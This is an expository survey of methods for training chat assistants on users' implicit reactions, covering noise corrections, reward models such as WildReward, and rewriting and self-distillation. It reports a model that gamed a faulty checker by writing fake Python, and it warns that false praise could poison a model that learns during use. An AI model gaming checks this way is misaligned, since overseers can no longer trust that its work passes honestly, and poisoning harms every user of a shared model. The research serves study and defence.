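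Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, documents a real ranking that reversed in this way, although the noisy signal came from language models instead of users. Two language models judged Gemma 3's and Qwen 2.5's answers to biology questions. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judges placed it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind, with confidence intervals that excluded a tie. Both judges were much worse at assessing Gemma's answers than Qwen's. One judge's slope was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's.

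Systematic errors can also ruin training. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic using deliberately faulty automatic checkers. One checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", and the model learned to write imitation Python code with an arbitrary result. Gupta and Joshi report that its final accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with a correct checker.

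Another version accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one, much as a user might overlook a small mistake. By about step 50 of training, nearly every wrong answer passed, and the model stopped improving. Random errors mostly delayed learning, as did a fault that rejected correct answers in one format, which the model learned to avoid. The share of errors at the start of training did not predict whether learning would stall or only be delayed.

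### Which users react

Systematic error can also arise before any answers are compared, because some users react more than others. Suppose coding questions make up 20% of conversations but 60% of ratings. If 60% of coding answers and 90% of other answers are good, an estimate based on the ratings would be that 72% of all answers are good, when the true share is 84%.

*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) proposes estimating quality within each topic and then weighting the topics by their share of all conversations. In this example, that would recover the correct 84%. The method assumes that, within a topic, the chance of feedback doesn't depend on whether the answer was good. If dissatisfied people who asked about code were twice as likely to leave a rating as satisfied ones, the estimate for coding answers would be 43% instead of 60%, and weighting the topics could not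 correct that error.

Differences in topic can also make the same assistant look better in one product than in another. If half of its conversations in one product are about coding, 75% of its answers there will be good, and users will rephrase after 17.5% of them. In a product where only a fifth are about coding, users will rephrase after 14.8%. A developer might attribute the lower rate to the second product's settings, when it came entirely from easier questions.

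Patience has similar effects. After a bad answer, a patient user may rephrase while an impatient one leaves, so a product with many impatient users can get fewer rephrasings and look better than it is. Waiting times can make this noise depend on the response, as in Chai's tests, where slower replies shortened conversations.

Silence is especially hard to interpret when the only signal is positive, such as a user copying an answer. Users often copy a useful fact but rarely copy a reply they enjoyed in a casual chat, as Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, point out. Their method estimates two probabilities for each answer, that the user liked it and that the user would act on liking it. If these are 80% and 25%, the probability that a user liked an answer they didn't copy is

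(0.8 × 0.75) / (1 − 0.8 × 0.25) = 0.75.

The method then trains on the uncopied answer as 75% good and 25% bad. This removes the bias if both estimates are right, but logs only record how often people copy, which is the product of the two. Estimates of 40% and 50% would predict the same 20% copying rate, so the method needs further assumptions to separate dislike from inactivity. The researchers tested it by simulating copying on answers that already had ratings, not by using real users' behaviour.

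### Which answer caused the reaction

A user's complaint may be about an earlier answer than the one it follows. A user might receive a spreadsheet formula, ask for a chart and only then notice that the formula gets the dates wrong. Their complaint then follows the chart, even though the chart is good. Liu and colleagues found that complaints were frequent in later turns, where more earlier answers could have caused them.

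Suppose half of the rephrasings caused by bad answers in the running example come one answer late. The rate directly after bad answers falls by 20 points, while late rephrasings add about 4 points to the rate after every answer. Users then rephrase after about 24% of bad answers and 14% of good ones, so the slope for single answers falls from 0.3 to 0.1. Comparisons between whole assistants hardly change, because each late reaction still counts against the assistant that caused it. But a developer who trains on individual answers would need about nine times as much data.

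To get more labels, Peng and colleagues also give a positive label to some unclear reactions that are on the same subject as an answer the user praised and within two turns of it. This is reasonable if the quality of answers stays steady within a conversation, but it can reward a bad answer near a good one.

Even when it is clear which answer a user reacted to, the part of the system that a developer wants to train may not have caused the reaction. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) describes an assistant that looks up notes about a user's preferences before it answers. The system gives a positive reaction a weight of 0.6 if it had found a relevant note and 0.3 if it had not. These weights are rules of thumb, not measured probabilities.

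### Correcting for known flip rates

A developer who knows the flip rates can build them into training. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, correct the loss, the number that measures how wrong a prediction is and that training tries to reduce. For a prediction *t* and an observed label *y*, which is either +1 or −1, the corrected loss is

[(1 − ρ(−*y*)) × ℓ(*t*, *y*) − ρ(*y*) × ℓ(*t*, −*y*)] / (1 − ρ(+1) − ρ(−1)),

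where ℓ is the ordinary loss and ρ(*y*) is the flip rate when the true label is *y*. Averaged over the random flips, this equals the loss on the true label.

The correction matters when a developer trains a classifier to sort answers into good and bad. In the running example, even an answer that is certainly bad has a 60% chance of no rephrasing, so a classifier that always predicted the more likely reaction would call every answer good. A second method in the same paper weights the two kinds of error differently, which amounts to moving the cut-off. Here it would call an answer bad if the predicted chance of a rephrasing exceeded 25%, halfway between 10% and 40%.

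Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, apply the same idea to rewards. If the true reward is 1 for a good answer and 0 for a bad one, their formula simplifies to

corrected reward = (*s* − *b*) / (1 − *a* − *b*).

An answer that is not followed by a rephrasing gets a reward of (1 − 0.6) / 0.3 = 1.33, and one that is gets −2. Good answers average 0.9 × 1.33 − 0.1 × 2 = 1, and bad ones average 0.6 × 1.33 − 0.4 × 2 = 0. Individual rewards vary more than before, and the paper's upper limit on the number of samples needed grows with 1 / (1 − *a* − *b*)², which is about 11 here.

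This correction shifts and stretches every reward by the same amount, so it can't change a ranking by itself. It becomes useful for ranking when different kinds of answer have different flip rates and the developer knows the rates for each. The formula then gives 0.85 for assistant B and (0.867 − 0.75) / 0.15 = 0.78 for assistant C, which restores the true order. But if the developer applies B's rates to C, the estimate for C is 0.89, and C's false lead grows from 1.2 points to 4.

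Flip rates are rarely known. Wang, Liu and Li estimate them by observing the reward for the same action many times and inferring the true reward. Chat assistants seldom give the same answer to the same request often enough for this. A majority vote among users would also fail in the running example, because most users don't rephrase even after a bad answer. *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) shows how to train without knowing the rates. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) studies errors that vary from one example to the next, which earlier corrections had not covered.

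### Checking a sample by hand

Experts can estimate the flip rates by judging a sample of answers. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) use the same straight line for language models that grade answers, and invert it to estimate true accuracy. Their formula for the remaining uncertainty implies that, for assistant A, a developer would need to label about 2,000 randomly chosen answers to estimate the share of good ones to within five points either way, even with unlimited conversations. Estimating that share from the labels alone, without the log, would take only about 250.

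Estimating flip rates to correct a weak signal therefore makes sense mainly if the developer can reuse them for many versions of an assistant. Reusing them is risky, as Fiedler found with the biology questions. When he applied one set of error rates to both models, Gemma's false deficit grew from 12.7 points to 33.0 with one judge and from 11.5 to 21.8 with the other. Separate rates for each model avoided the confident mistake, but the confidence interval for the first judge then ran from −63.5 to +52.8 points.

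A developer can also use a sample of true labels to check whether users rephrase equally often after each assistant's bad answers. If they rephrase after 40% of B's bad answers but only 25% of C's, the developer needs about 150 bad answers from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Finding them would mean judging roughly 1,000 of B's answers and 700 of C's. That many labels would also give a fair idea of which assistant is better.

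Changing the product might make the signal more informative. *Feedback by Design* (2026) identifies four barriers to useful feedback, including the difficulty of verifying an answer. The researchers built an interface that, among other things, helps users verify answers, and found that users gave more feedback, and more specific feedback, than with ordinary ChatGPT. If users also caught more of the mistakes, the slope would rise.

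### Randomisation and comparison within a user

Randomly assigning users to assistants gives each assistant, on average, users with the same mix of topics, habits and patience. This requires enough traffic and a willingness to give some users the worse assistant. But randomisation doesn't correct errors in the signal that the answers cause. Assistant C would win even a perfectly randomised test, because its tone would hide its mistakes from whichever users it got.

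Comparing a user's reaction with their usual behaviour removes differences in habit between users. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* keeps a running average of each user's rewards and learns from how far each new reward differs from it. Suppose one user rephrases half of their requests and another only 5%. With *s* as the signal, their averages are 0.5 and 0.95, so a rephrasing counts as −0.5 for the first and −0.95 for the second. The average is unreliable until the developer has several reactions from a user, which excludes many occasional users.

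*UPSHIFT* (2026) makes a narrower comparison, between the answers just before and just after a user gives feedback. It assumes that, on average, the user prefers the later answer. A single correction may fail because the model misunderstands it or the user changes their mind, but the paper's hypothesis is that many corrections together point towards what that user prefers. Both answers are for the same user and the same original request. The method still depends on the user noticing that something was wrong, so a mistake hidden by a confident tone would never enter the data.

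## Turning the next message into a score

To train on individual answers, a developer needs a number for each one. The labels for Chai's reward model recorded only whether users wrote again. A language model can instead read the next message and score how favourable it was. This works for almost any reaction, but it discards everything else in the message. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) give the example of a message that corrects a fact, sets a length limit, and asks for a kitchen analogy and an unrelated poem. Training on a score of −1 would make the whole previous answer less likely, including the parts that were fine.

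### ReSpect's labels for its own conversations

In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*, Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024) had a model label users' reactions in its own past conversations. Their method, ReSpect, relies on people expressing approval and frustration in similar words across tasks. Phrases such as "great!" or "not again" can be interpreted without understanding the task. A model might therefore detect that it failed even when it could not yet have done better.

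The researchers tested this with a game. A crowdworker and the model saw the same ten abstract shapes in different orders, and the crowdworker had to get the model to select three to five target shapes that only the crowdworker knew. The crowdworker could describe a shape in any way, for instance as a bat, while the model could only select or deselect shapes. The game succeeded once the model had selected exactly the right shapes, and failed if it hadn't done so after 20 turns. The model was IDEFICS2-8B, which accepts text and images, and the researchers had first trained it on 25 games between people.

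After each round of games, the original IDEFICS2-8B read the conversations without seeing the shapes and labelled the user's reaction to each move as positive, neutral or negative. Another version used only positive and negative labels. The model was instructed that negative feedback often contains words such as "no" or "undo", and that positive feedback may consist of simply moving on. The last move of each game got no label because nobody replied to it.

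The simplest way to train on these labels, filtered fine-tuning, imitates the moves labelled positive and ignores the rest. A second method also uses the negative labels. It gives a positive move a reward *R* of 1, a neutral one 0 and a negative one −0.1, then changes the model's parameters in proportion to

*w* × *R* × ∇ log P(*y* | *x*),

where P(*y* | *x*) is the probability of move *y* after conversation *x*, and ∇ log P(*y* | *x*) is the direction that makes the move more probable, as in CONQUER. The weight *w* is 1 for positive moves. For negative ones it is the move's current probability divided by its probability when the model made it. If that has fallen from 0.5 to 0.05, *w* is 0.1 and the move's total weight is only −0.01. Without *w*, training would keep pushing down a move that the model had already learned to avoid, because the logarithm of a probability has no lower limit.

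Filtered fine-tuning with two labels worked best. Over six rounds, with about 330 games in each, the share of successful games rose from 31% to 82%, compared with 100% for pairs of people. The average game shortened from 8.9 turns to 6.7. The crowdworkers might simply have become better at instructing the model, so the researchers brought back the initial version in the last round. It succeeded in 33% of its games, so practice explains very little of the gain.

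The methods that also used negative labels did worse. Chen and colleagues explain that when a model has many possible moves, learning that one was wrong reveals little about which would have been right. Using three labels instead of two didn't help either. The labeller then classed more favourable reactions as neutral, which left fewer examples to learn from. In both versions, crowdworkers who checked the labels found that more than 90% of the reactions labelled positive were positive or neutral.

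The game suits the method unusually well because the crowdworkers knew the right answer and could see every mistake immediately, unlike many people who ask an assistant a question. The researchers also trained the model only on the game, and they think it probably lost some of its other abilities.

### Praised and criticised answers

*Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* tested whether labels from ordinary chats are good enough to train on. The researchers used the language model Mixtral-8x7B to search the 334,319 conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M that had more than one exchange, and extracted 173,859 cases of feedback, about 15 negative for every positive. In the conversations a researcher had labelled by hand, Mixtral found 58 of the 101 real cases and added 76 false ones. Among the cases it found, it never confused praise with criticism.

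Asking Mixtral for a satisfaction rating from 1 to 5, instead of the five types of feedback, worked much worse. It marked 693 passages, and none matched the hand-labelled feedback. It often rated the user's original request, which came before any answer. Asking it to rate its confidence in each case didn't help, because it gave the top rating more than 96% of the time.

The researchers first trained three small models to imitate 8,448 praised answers. They then trained the largest, Mistral 7B, on both praised and criticised answers. They used only criticism that pointed out an error, which they considered the strongest negative signal, and discarded much of it to balance the two groups.

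Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs a better and a worse answer to the same request, but a log usually contains only one answer. The researchers therefore used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which needs only a label of desirable or undesirable for each answer. KTO calculates the ratio of an answer's probability under the model being trained to its probability under a frozen copy of the starting model. Training raises this ratio for desirable answers and lowers it for undesirable ones. The adjustments shrink when the ratio is very high or very low, which limits the effect of any single label.

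The table shows how often three automatic judges (two reward models and GPT-4) preferred the trained Mistral 7B to the original. As a control, the researchers trained another version on randomly chosen answers from the same collection.

| Judge | Random answers | Praised answers | Praised and criticised answers (KTO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-RM-7b | 64% | 70% | 74% |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM | 68% | 72% | 75% |
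| GPT-4 | 75% | 78% | 79% |

Most of the improvement came from training on chats at all, whether or not users had praised the answers. The original Mistral 7B had not learned to behave as a chat assistant, so almost any sample of chats would have helped it. Chen and colleagues also point out that many of the answers came from stronger models. Choosing praised answers added three to six points, and KTO added another one to four. However, the KTO version received more training than the others, and no control used the same answers with shuffled labels, so the labels may not account for all of KTO's gain.

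KTO did badly in the shape game. With two labels, the model deteriorated in the second and third rounds and began to produce invalid commands such as "Deselect select". The researchers suspect that KTO works poorly with repeated training. With KTO, they continued from the previous round's model each time, whereas with the other methods they started afresh.

### How probable a complaint would be

Both methods need users to react before they can score an answer. *Aligning Language Models Using Follow-up Likelihood as Reward Signal* (2024) scores answers without users, based on the probability a language model assigns to certain reactions. The theory is that a model trained on conversations has learned that people thank an assistant for good answers and complain about bad ones.

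The researchers wrote 30 satisfied and 30 dissatisfied reactions, ten of each about whether the answer was understandable, engaging and in line with the instructions. "That makes perfect sense!" and "That makes no sense!" form one pair. The reward for answer *y* to request *x* is

reward = average of log P(*f*⁺ | *x*, *y*) − average of log P(*f*⁻ | *x*, *y*),

where *f*⁺ stands for a satisfied reaction and *f*⁻ for a dissatisfied one. The log probability of a reaction is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, the words and word fragments that the model predicts one at a time.

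Suppose the two averages are −12 and −15 for one answer, and −10 and −11 for another. The first answer gets a reward of 3 and the second gets 1, even though satisfied reactions are more probable after the second. Subtracting matters because some answers make any comment more probable, for instance by ending with "What do you think?".

Llama-3-8B-Instruct used this reward to choose between the two answers in each pair across eight test sets, and picked the preferred one 66.4% of the time on average. Its accuracy was 57.5% with only the dissatisfied reactions and 54.7%, not much better than guessing, with only the satisfied ones. ArmoRM, a reward model trained on about a million comparisons annotated by people or GPT-4, averaged 76.3% on seven of the sets. The eighth was left out because ArmoRM had been trained on it.

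The researchers narrowed the gap, raising accuracy to 71.0%, by training Llama on 100,000 written comments about answers, which GPT-3.5 had rephrased to sound like a user's reactions. But the comments came from outside evaluators, so this version depends on their judgement of the answers.

To use the reward in training, the researchers had a model write several answers to each of 100,000 requests and applied DPO to the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. On AlpacaEval, where a language model compares answers with GPT-4's, Llama's length-corrected win rate rose from 28.7% to 33.2%, while Qwen2-7B's fell slightly, from 29.7% to 28.8%. Both reached about 34% with the scorer trained on comments. In a comparison on another set of requests, Llama reached 32.6% when the untrained scorer chose the pairs and 41.4% when ArmoRM did.

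These rewards are a model's predictions about users, so they can't add information the model lacks. If the model misses a confidently stated mistake, it will predict that the user thanks the assistant. Real users can sometimes catch the mistake because they run the code or know the town being described.

### WildReward's four grades

Peng and colleagues returned to real reactions but kept more than their polarity. Their labeller, gpt-oss-120b, sorted next messages from WildChat into four grades:

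1. explicit rejection
2. correction of an error
3. positive engagement, such as a relevant follow-up question
4. explicit satisfaction

It put a message in a fifth category, neutral ambiguity, unless there was strong evidence for one of the grades. The researchers excluded the ambiguous cases, except those they reclassified as positive because of nearby praise. The resulting dataset, WildFB, has about 186,000 examples, each with the earlier conversation, the request, the answer and its grade.

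The reclassified cases added about 12,300 positive examples, an increase of 29%. This implies that roughly 55,000 of WildFB's examples, or three in ten, are positive. Since explicit thanks are rare in WildChat, most of these are probably follow-up questions, which are weak evidence of satisfaction.

The reward model, WildReward, learns from the grades by ordinal regression, a method for categories that have an order but not necessarily equal gaps between them. For each answer it estimates three probabilities: *P*₁ that the grade is above 1, *P*₂ that it is above 2 and *P*₃ that it is above 3. If the true grade is *g*, the loss is

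−Σₖ [I(*g* > *k*) × log *P*ₖ + (1 − I(*g* > *k*)) × log(1 − *P*ₖ)], for *k* = 1, 2, 3,

where I(*g* > *k*) is 1 if the grade is above *k* and 0 otherwise. The final reward is 1 + *P*₁ + *P*₂ + *P*₃, which is the expected grade.

For example, if the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the reward is 2.6. If the user's reaction was grade 3, the loss is −log 0.9 − log 0.6 − log 0.9, or about 0.72, and most of it comes from the 0.6 probability that the grade was above 2. The final reward counts each step between grades as one point, so it assumes that the step from rejection to correction is as large as the step from engagement to satisfaction, although training doesn't make that assumption.

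Peng and colleagues compared WildReward with eight conventional reward models, most of them trained on large sets of comparisons. The table gives the results for the 8-billion-parameter WildReward and for the best conventional model on each test.

| Benchmark | WildReward | Best conventional model |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 86.0% | 95.1% |
| RM-Bench Hard | 69.7% | 62.8% |
| PPE, human preferences | 62.5% | 64.6% |
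| PPE, correctness | 65.6% | 64.4% |
| JudgeBench | 66.0% | 70.2% |

WildReward had its clearest lead on RM-Bench Hard, which tests whether a reward model can choose the correct answer when length and style favour the wrong one. The researchers suggest this is because real users complain about long answers that are wrong. But WildReward started from Qwen3, a newer language model than those behind most of its rivals, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the lead came from the data.

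The researchers also found that, for datasets of equal size, those with ten times as many users consistently produced better reward models. This is another reason to use logs rather than a few hired raters.

Correcting 0.3% of the labels had a very large effect on safety. The researchers used gpt-oss-120b to find complaints about refusals that had been correct, and it fixed about 572 labels. When they retrained the 4-billion-parameter version of the reward model without this correction, its accuracy at preferring a refusal to a harmful answer fell from 90.4% to 28.5%, while its accuracy at preferring a helpful answer to an unnecessary refusal rose from 72.0% to 97.0%. The model had learned to give refusals lower scores in general. Average label quality would hardly have revealed the problem, because the errors were concentrated in one kind of answer.

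### Training an assistant with WildReward

WildReward also improved Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model that had already received extensive preference training. The researchers generated eight answers from the model for each of 20,000 requests and applied DPO to the ones WildReward scored highest and lowest. They generated the answers during training so that the data always reflected the model's current behaviour.

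The model's average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1% to 62.6%, compared with 60.4% when ArmoRM supplied the scores. When the model wrote its answers in advance, four per request, the average reached only 58.6%. The researchers attribute this to the fixed answers no longer matching what the model would write as training went on. This limits what a developer can gain from old logs alone, because a user's reaction applies only to the answer that the user saw, whereas a reward model can score new ones.

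The largest gains were on AlpacaEval, from 33.1% to 41.3%, and Arena Hard, from 55.7% to 63.5%. Language models judge the responses on both benchmarks, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that such judges often fail to recognize an answer that user feedback has corrected. But scores also rose on two mathematics tests with definite answers, from 83.6% to 87.9% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 51.6% on MATH-500.

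### Learning during use

WildReward and ReSpect collect users' reactions first and train on them later. The assistant in *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* adapts after each message without changing its language model. It keeps notes such as "when solving algebra, show each step", and uses a set of numbers for each user, called a vector, to help decide which notes to consult.

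The system computes the reward with simple rules. Words such as "incorrect" or "redo" in the next message contribute −1, and words such as "thanks" or "continue" contribute up to +1. The system also measures how close the message is in meaning to the previous request, using cosine similarity, which has a maximum of 1. If the similarity is below 0.2, the system shrinks the reward, because the user has probably changed the subject and the message is weaker evidence about the last answer.

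The system then changes the user's vector in proportion to

*g* × (*r* − *b*) × (*v* − μ),

where *r* is the reward, *b* the user's average reward so far, *v* the average vector of the notes it consulted and μ the average over all the notes it considered, weighted by how likely it was to choose each. The factor *g* estimates how far the choice of notes was responsible. Suppose a user with an average reward of 0.2 writes "redo". If the system had found no relevant note, *g* is 0.9 and the first two factors multiply to −1.08, which moves the vector firmly away from the notes it used. If it had found a relevant note, *g* is only 0.2 and the product is −0.24, because the language model probably made the mistake.

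The researchers tested the system with 60 simulated users, each of whom had 60 sessions of mathematics or programming tasks. It completed 55.2% of the tasks, and an assistant that wrote itself a summary after each session completed 54.4%, a difference that is not statistically significant. But fewer of its sessions ran out of turns (26.4% against 28.8%), and its users had to write about 7% less.

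It is unclear whether the check for a change of subject helped. Moving its threshold from 0.2 to 0.1 or 0.3 had no effect on the vectors, perhaps because the simulated users rarely wrote messages in that range. Changing other parts of the rule had large effects. Adding misleading words to the negative list more than doubled the vectors' size and changed their directions considerably. Setting *g* to 1 throughout made them more than five times as large.

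Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw-RL*, updated the language model itself while people used it. Their system trains the model behind OpenClaw, an assistant that runs on the user's own computer. A second model scores each answer +1, −1 or 0 several times, based on the answer and the next message, and the majority score becomes the reward. Training runs in the background, so users don't wait for it.

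The researchers simulated a student who wanted homework that didn't look AI-written, a teaching assistant who wanted detailed grading and a teacher who wanted friendly comments. They trained the model after every 16 samples and counted a preference as learned once the model had satisfied it in three consecutive sessions before the user mentioned it. With votes alone, learning a preference took an average of 14.1 sessions when the three users shared a model and 21.1 when each had their own. Adding hints taken from what the users wrote cut these averages to 10.3 and 15.0. Two systems that stored memories instead of changing the model needed about 15 sessions in either case, so votes alone had little or no advantage over storing memories.

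The targets were also easy to recognise. Grading counted as detailed if it was at least 100 tokens long, and comments counted as friendly if they contained phrases such as "well done!". The experiment therefore shows that a model can quickly learn what its users ask for, but it did not measure whether the grading was correct.

Learning during use also makes manipulation easier. Chen and colleagues warn that a malicious user could teach a model harmful behaviour by praising harmful answers. ReSpect trains in separate rounds, so a developer has time to inspect the data first, but a system that updates after every 16 samples leaves very little time for this. False praise would distort one person's vector in the note-taking assistant, but it could change everyone's answers in a shared model.

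## Learning from what the next message says

If an assistant answers "YES, water is wet" and the user replies "I said YES or NO only", a developer can record the complaint as −1, but its wording also shows that the assistant should have kept the "YES" and dropped the rest. Some replies contain less information. "That's incorrect" marks an answer as wrong without showing how to fix it, and "thanks, looks good" gives no reason to change anything. Training methods differ in how much of the wording they use. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) arranges them on a scale from those that keep the full critique to those that reduce it to a single number.

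### Rewriting the answer

A model can use the wording of a complaint to rewrite its answer, then be trained to prefer the new version. Jin and colleagues did this with conversations from WildChat. GPT-4o classified 36% of the users' messages sent after an answer as further attempts at the same request with some feedback, such as "Could you provide more details?". These messages averaged 272 characters, compared with 725 for opening requests.

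For each such message, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct revised the unsatisfactory answer. The researchers then applied DPO to the pair, with the revision *y*⁺ as the better answer and the original *y*⁻ as the worse one. They also had a model summarize the user's earlier conversations in a short description, or persona, *p*. Training raises

log σ(β × [log (P(*y*⁺ | *x*, *p*) / P₀(*y*⁺ | *x*, *p*)) − log (P(*y*⁻ | *x*, *p*) / P₀(*y*⁻ | *x*, *p*))]),

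where P is the model in training, P₀ a frozen copy of the starting model, σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β a setting that controls how strongly each preference counts. In the water example, *y*⁻ would be "YES, water is wet" and *y*⁺ would be "YES". Training makes the second more probable relative to the first, especially for users whose persona mentions a liking for short answers.

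Many requests get no useful reaction from the user, so the researchers used a second method for these. The model writes 64 answers, and a reward model scores each one in light of the persona. DPO then trains the model on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. In this method, the user's past messages influence training only through the persona.

The table shows how often OpenAI's o3 model preferred the trained model's answers to ChatGPT's original ones in conversations from 100 WildChat users that the researchers had set aside. The last column gives the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, whose requests include no user history.

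| Training | Fit to the user | Following instructions | Overall | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.2% | 30.6% | 32.5% | 20.9% |
| Rewrites made without the feedback | 52.5% | 41.3% | 46.3% | 34.7% |
| Rewrites guided by the feedback | 54.6% | 45.5% | 52.0% | 35.2% |
| Reward model without the persona | 52.7% | 43.3% | 47.9% | 77.0% |
| Reward model with the persona | 61.0% | 46.8% | 51.3% | 77.9% |

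Rewrites guided by the user's feedback raised the overall win rate by 19.5 points, but rewrites by a model that had not seen the feedback raised it by 13.8. The user's message therefore accounts for less than a third of the gain, and for almost none of it on AlpacaEval. In a human study, ten participants preferred the model trained on guided rewrites to the original Llama in 72.6% of comparisons, and the model trained with persona-based rewards in 74.0%. The study doesn't isolate the effect of the feedback, because it didn't include a model trained on unguided rewrites.

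The method also depends heavily on filtering. The researchers discarded any rewrite that the reward model scored below the original, along with other low-quality examples. In a separate comparison, guided rewrites improved the user-based results by 23.4 points with the filters and by only 2.5 without them. A user's message can help produce a better answer, but a separate check is needed to confirm that the new answer is better.

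Part of the noise may come from how the researchers prepared the data. To avoid training Llama on ChatGPT's writing, they kept the users' messages but replaced ChatGPT's answers with new ones generated by Llama. A user who asked for statistics was reacting to ChatGPT's answer, and Llama's answer may already have included some. A developer training on its own assistant's logs would not have this problem.

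Jin and colleagues also tested rewriting on mathematics. They took 10,000 faulty solutions in which human annotators had marked the errors, and simulated a user who pointed out where the error was ("Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error") but didn't correct it. After training on the revised solutions, Llama's average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks, two of which were not about mathematics, rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. Feedback that only locates an error can therefore be enough to improve a model. But these simulated complaints relied on careful human annotation, whereas real users may object to a correct step.

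### Crediting each word of the old answer

A rewrite can also change things the user never mentioned, and DPO then trains on those changes too. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this by not generating a new answer. They calculate how probable each part of the old answer would have been if the model had known the user's next message.

The model first scores its old answer *y* in the normal way, given only the conversation *x*. The researchers then add the user's next message *o* to the prompt, with a note that it is a future message the model should use as guidance, and the model scores the same answer again. Token number *i* receives the credit

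*A*ᵢ = log P(*y*ᵢ | *x*, *o*, *y*₁…*y*ᵢ₋₁) − log P(*y*ᵢ | *x*, *y*₁…*y*ᵢ₋₁).

A token's credit is positive if the message makes the token more probable and negative if the message makes it less probable. Training changes the model's parameters in proportion to the sum of *A*ᵢ × ∇ log P(*y*ᵢ | *x*, *y*₁…*y*ᵢ₋₁). Each token therefore has its own reward, whereas CONQUER and ReSpect used one reward for a whole choice or move. The researchers call this self-distillation because the model learns to imitate its own predictions, made after reading the message.

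Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gave "YES" a probability of 0.7 before reading the complaint about the water answer and 0.9 afterwards. The credit for "YES" is log(0.9/0.7), or +0.25. The probability of the comma that follows falls from 0.6 to 0.03, for a credit of −3.0. The probability of the next word, "water", might fall only from 0.5 to 0.4, for a credit of −0.22, because a sentence about water is still likely once the answer has continued past "YES" with a comma. Training therefore slightly encourages "YES" and mostly discourages the comma, where the answer should have stopped. A score of −1 for the whole answer would have discouraged "YES" as well.

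### The link to the user's hidden reward

Kleine Buening and colleagues show that the log-ratio for a whole answer tracks the user's hidden reward under two assumptions, which they describe as clearly idealized. The first is that users tend to send whichever message will serve them best. In symbols, the probability of message *o* after answer *y* is

p(*o* | *x*, *y*) = p(*o* | *x*) × exp(*r*(*x*, *y*, *o*)) / *Z*(*x*, *y*),

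where p(*o* | *x*) is how common the message is in general, *r*(*x*, *y*, *o*) is the reward of continuing in that way, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. The second assumption is that a model that reads the message updates its view of the answer by Bayes' rule, so that P(*y* | *x*, *o*) is proportional to P(*y* | *x*) × p(*o* | *x*, *y*). Combining the two gives

log [P(*y* | *x*, *o*) / P(*y* | *x*)] = log [p(*o* | *x*, *y*) / p(*o* | *x*)] = *r*(*x*, *y*, *o*) − log *Z*(*x*, *y*).

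Averaged over the messages a user might send, the right-hand side becomes *r*(*x*, *y*) − log *Z*(*x*, *y*), the hidden reward minus a correction.

This argument has two weaknesses. *Z* depends on the answer, so a higher log-ratio need not mean a higher reward. The second assumption also conflicts with the water example. Users are more likely to write "I said YES or NO only" after the long answer than after a bare "YES", so Bayes' rule would make the long answer more probable after the model reads the complaint. The method instead makes it less probable, because the prompt presents the complaint as guidance for a better answer. The case for the method therefore rests on the experiments.

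### Results on real conversations

The researchers trained four small models on 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, a selection of about 3% of WildChat in which users expressed dissatisfaction or asked for corrections. They also trained one of the models on 14,000 random WildChat conversations. In the table, IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. The hard prompts are mostly mathematics and coding, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning.

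| Model and training | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | Arena-Hard, creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 49.3 | 83.9 | 14.0 | 13.7 | 62.5 |
| Self-distillation, selected conversations | 51.9 | 85.0 | 15.5 | 16.2 | 63.3 |
| Self-distillation, random conversations | 50.7 | 84.5 | 13.4 | 14.0 | 62.4 |
| Qwen3-4B before training | 37.9 | 81.9 | 9.0 | 8.0 | 58.1 |
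| Self-distillation, selected conversations | 46.1 | 83.2 | 7.8 | 7.9 | 58.0 |
| Imitating the logged answers | 18.9 | 73.2 | 3.1 | 12.6 | 51.2 |

With the selected conversations, Qwen3-8B improved on every test. Two versions of Olmo3-7B mostly made small gains. Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on the hard prompts. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that smaller models are less reliable at working out what a user's message implies. Or the model may have become better at the style that AlpacaEval's judge scores highly, but not at solving problems.

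The last row rules out imitation of the logged answers as the explanation for the gains. The raw Mistral 7B in the previous section improved after imitating almost any chats, but Qwen3-4B was already a capable assistant, and imitating the same logged answers made it much worse on four of the five tests. Those answers came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, so the method was crediting and penalising other models' words, which the researchers acknowledge biases the training signal.

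### Messages that have nothing to do with the answer

In ordinary logs, the next message is often a new request, which CONQUER's rule would count as approval. With self-distillation, an unrelated request should ideally have no effect, since it gives the model no basis for revising the old answer.

Kleine Buening and colleagues checked this by plotting the credit for each token in 24 example interactions. In one, the assistant drafted a friendly email to a teammate. When the next message was "Rewrite in a formal, professional tone", words such as "Hey", "Quick" and "Just" received large negative credits. When the next message was "What is 27*4?", the credits were close to zero throughout the email. So the method can largely ignore a change of subject without a separate classifier to detect it.

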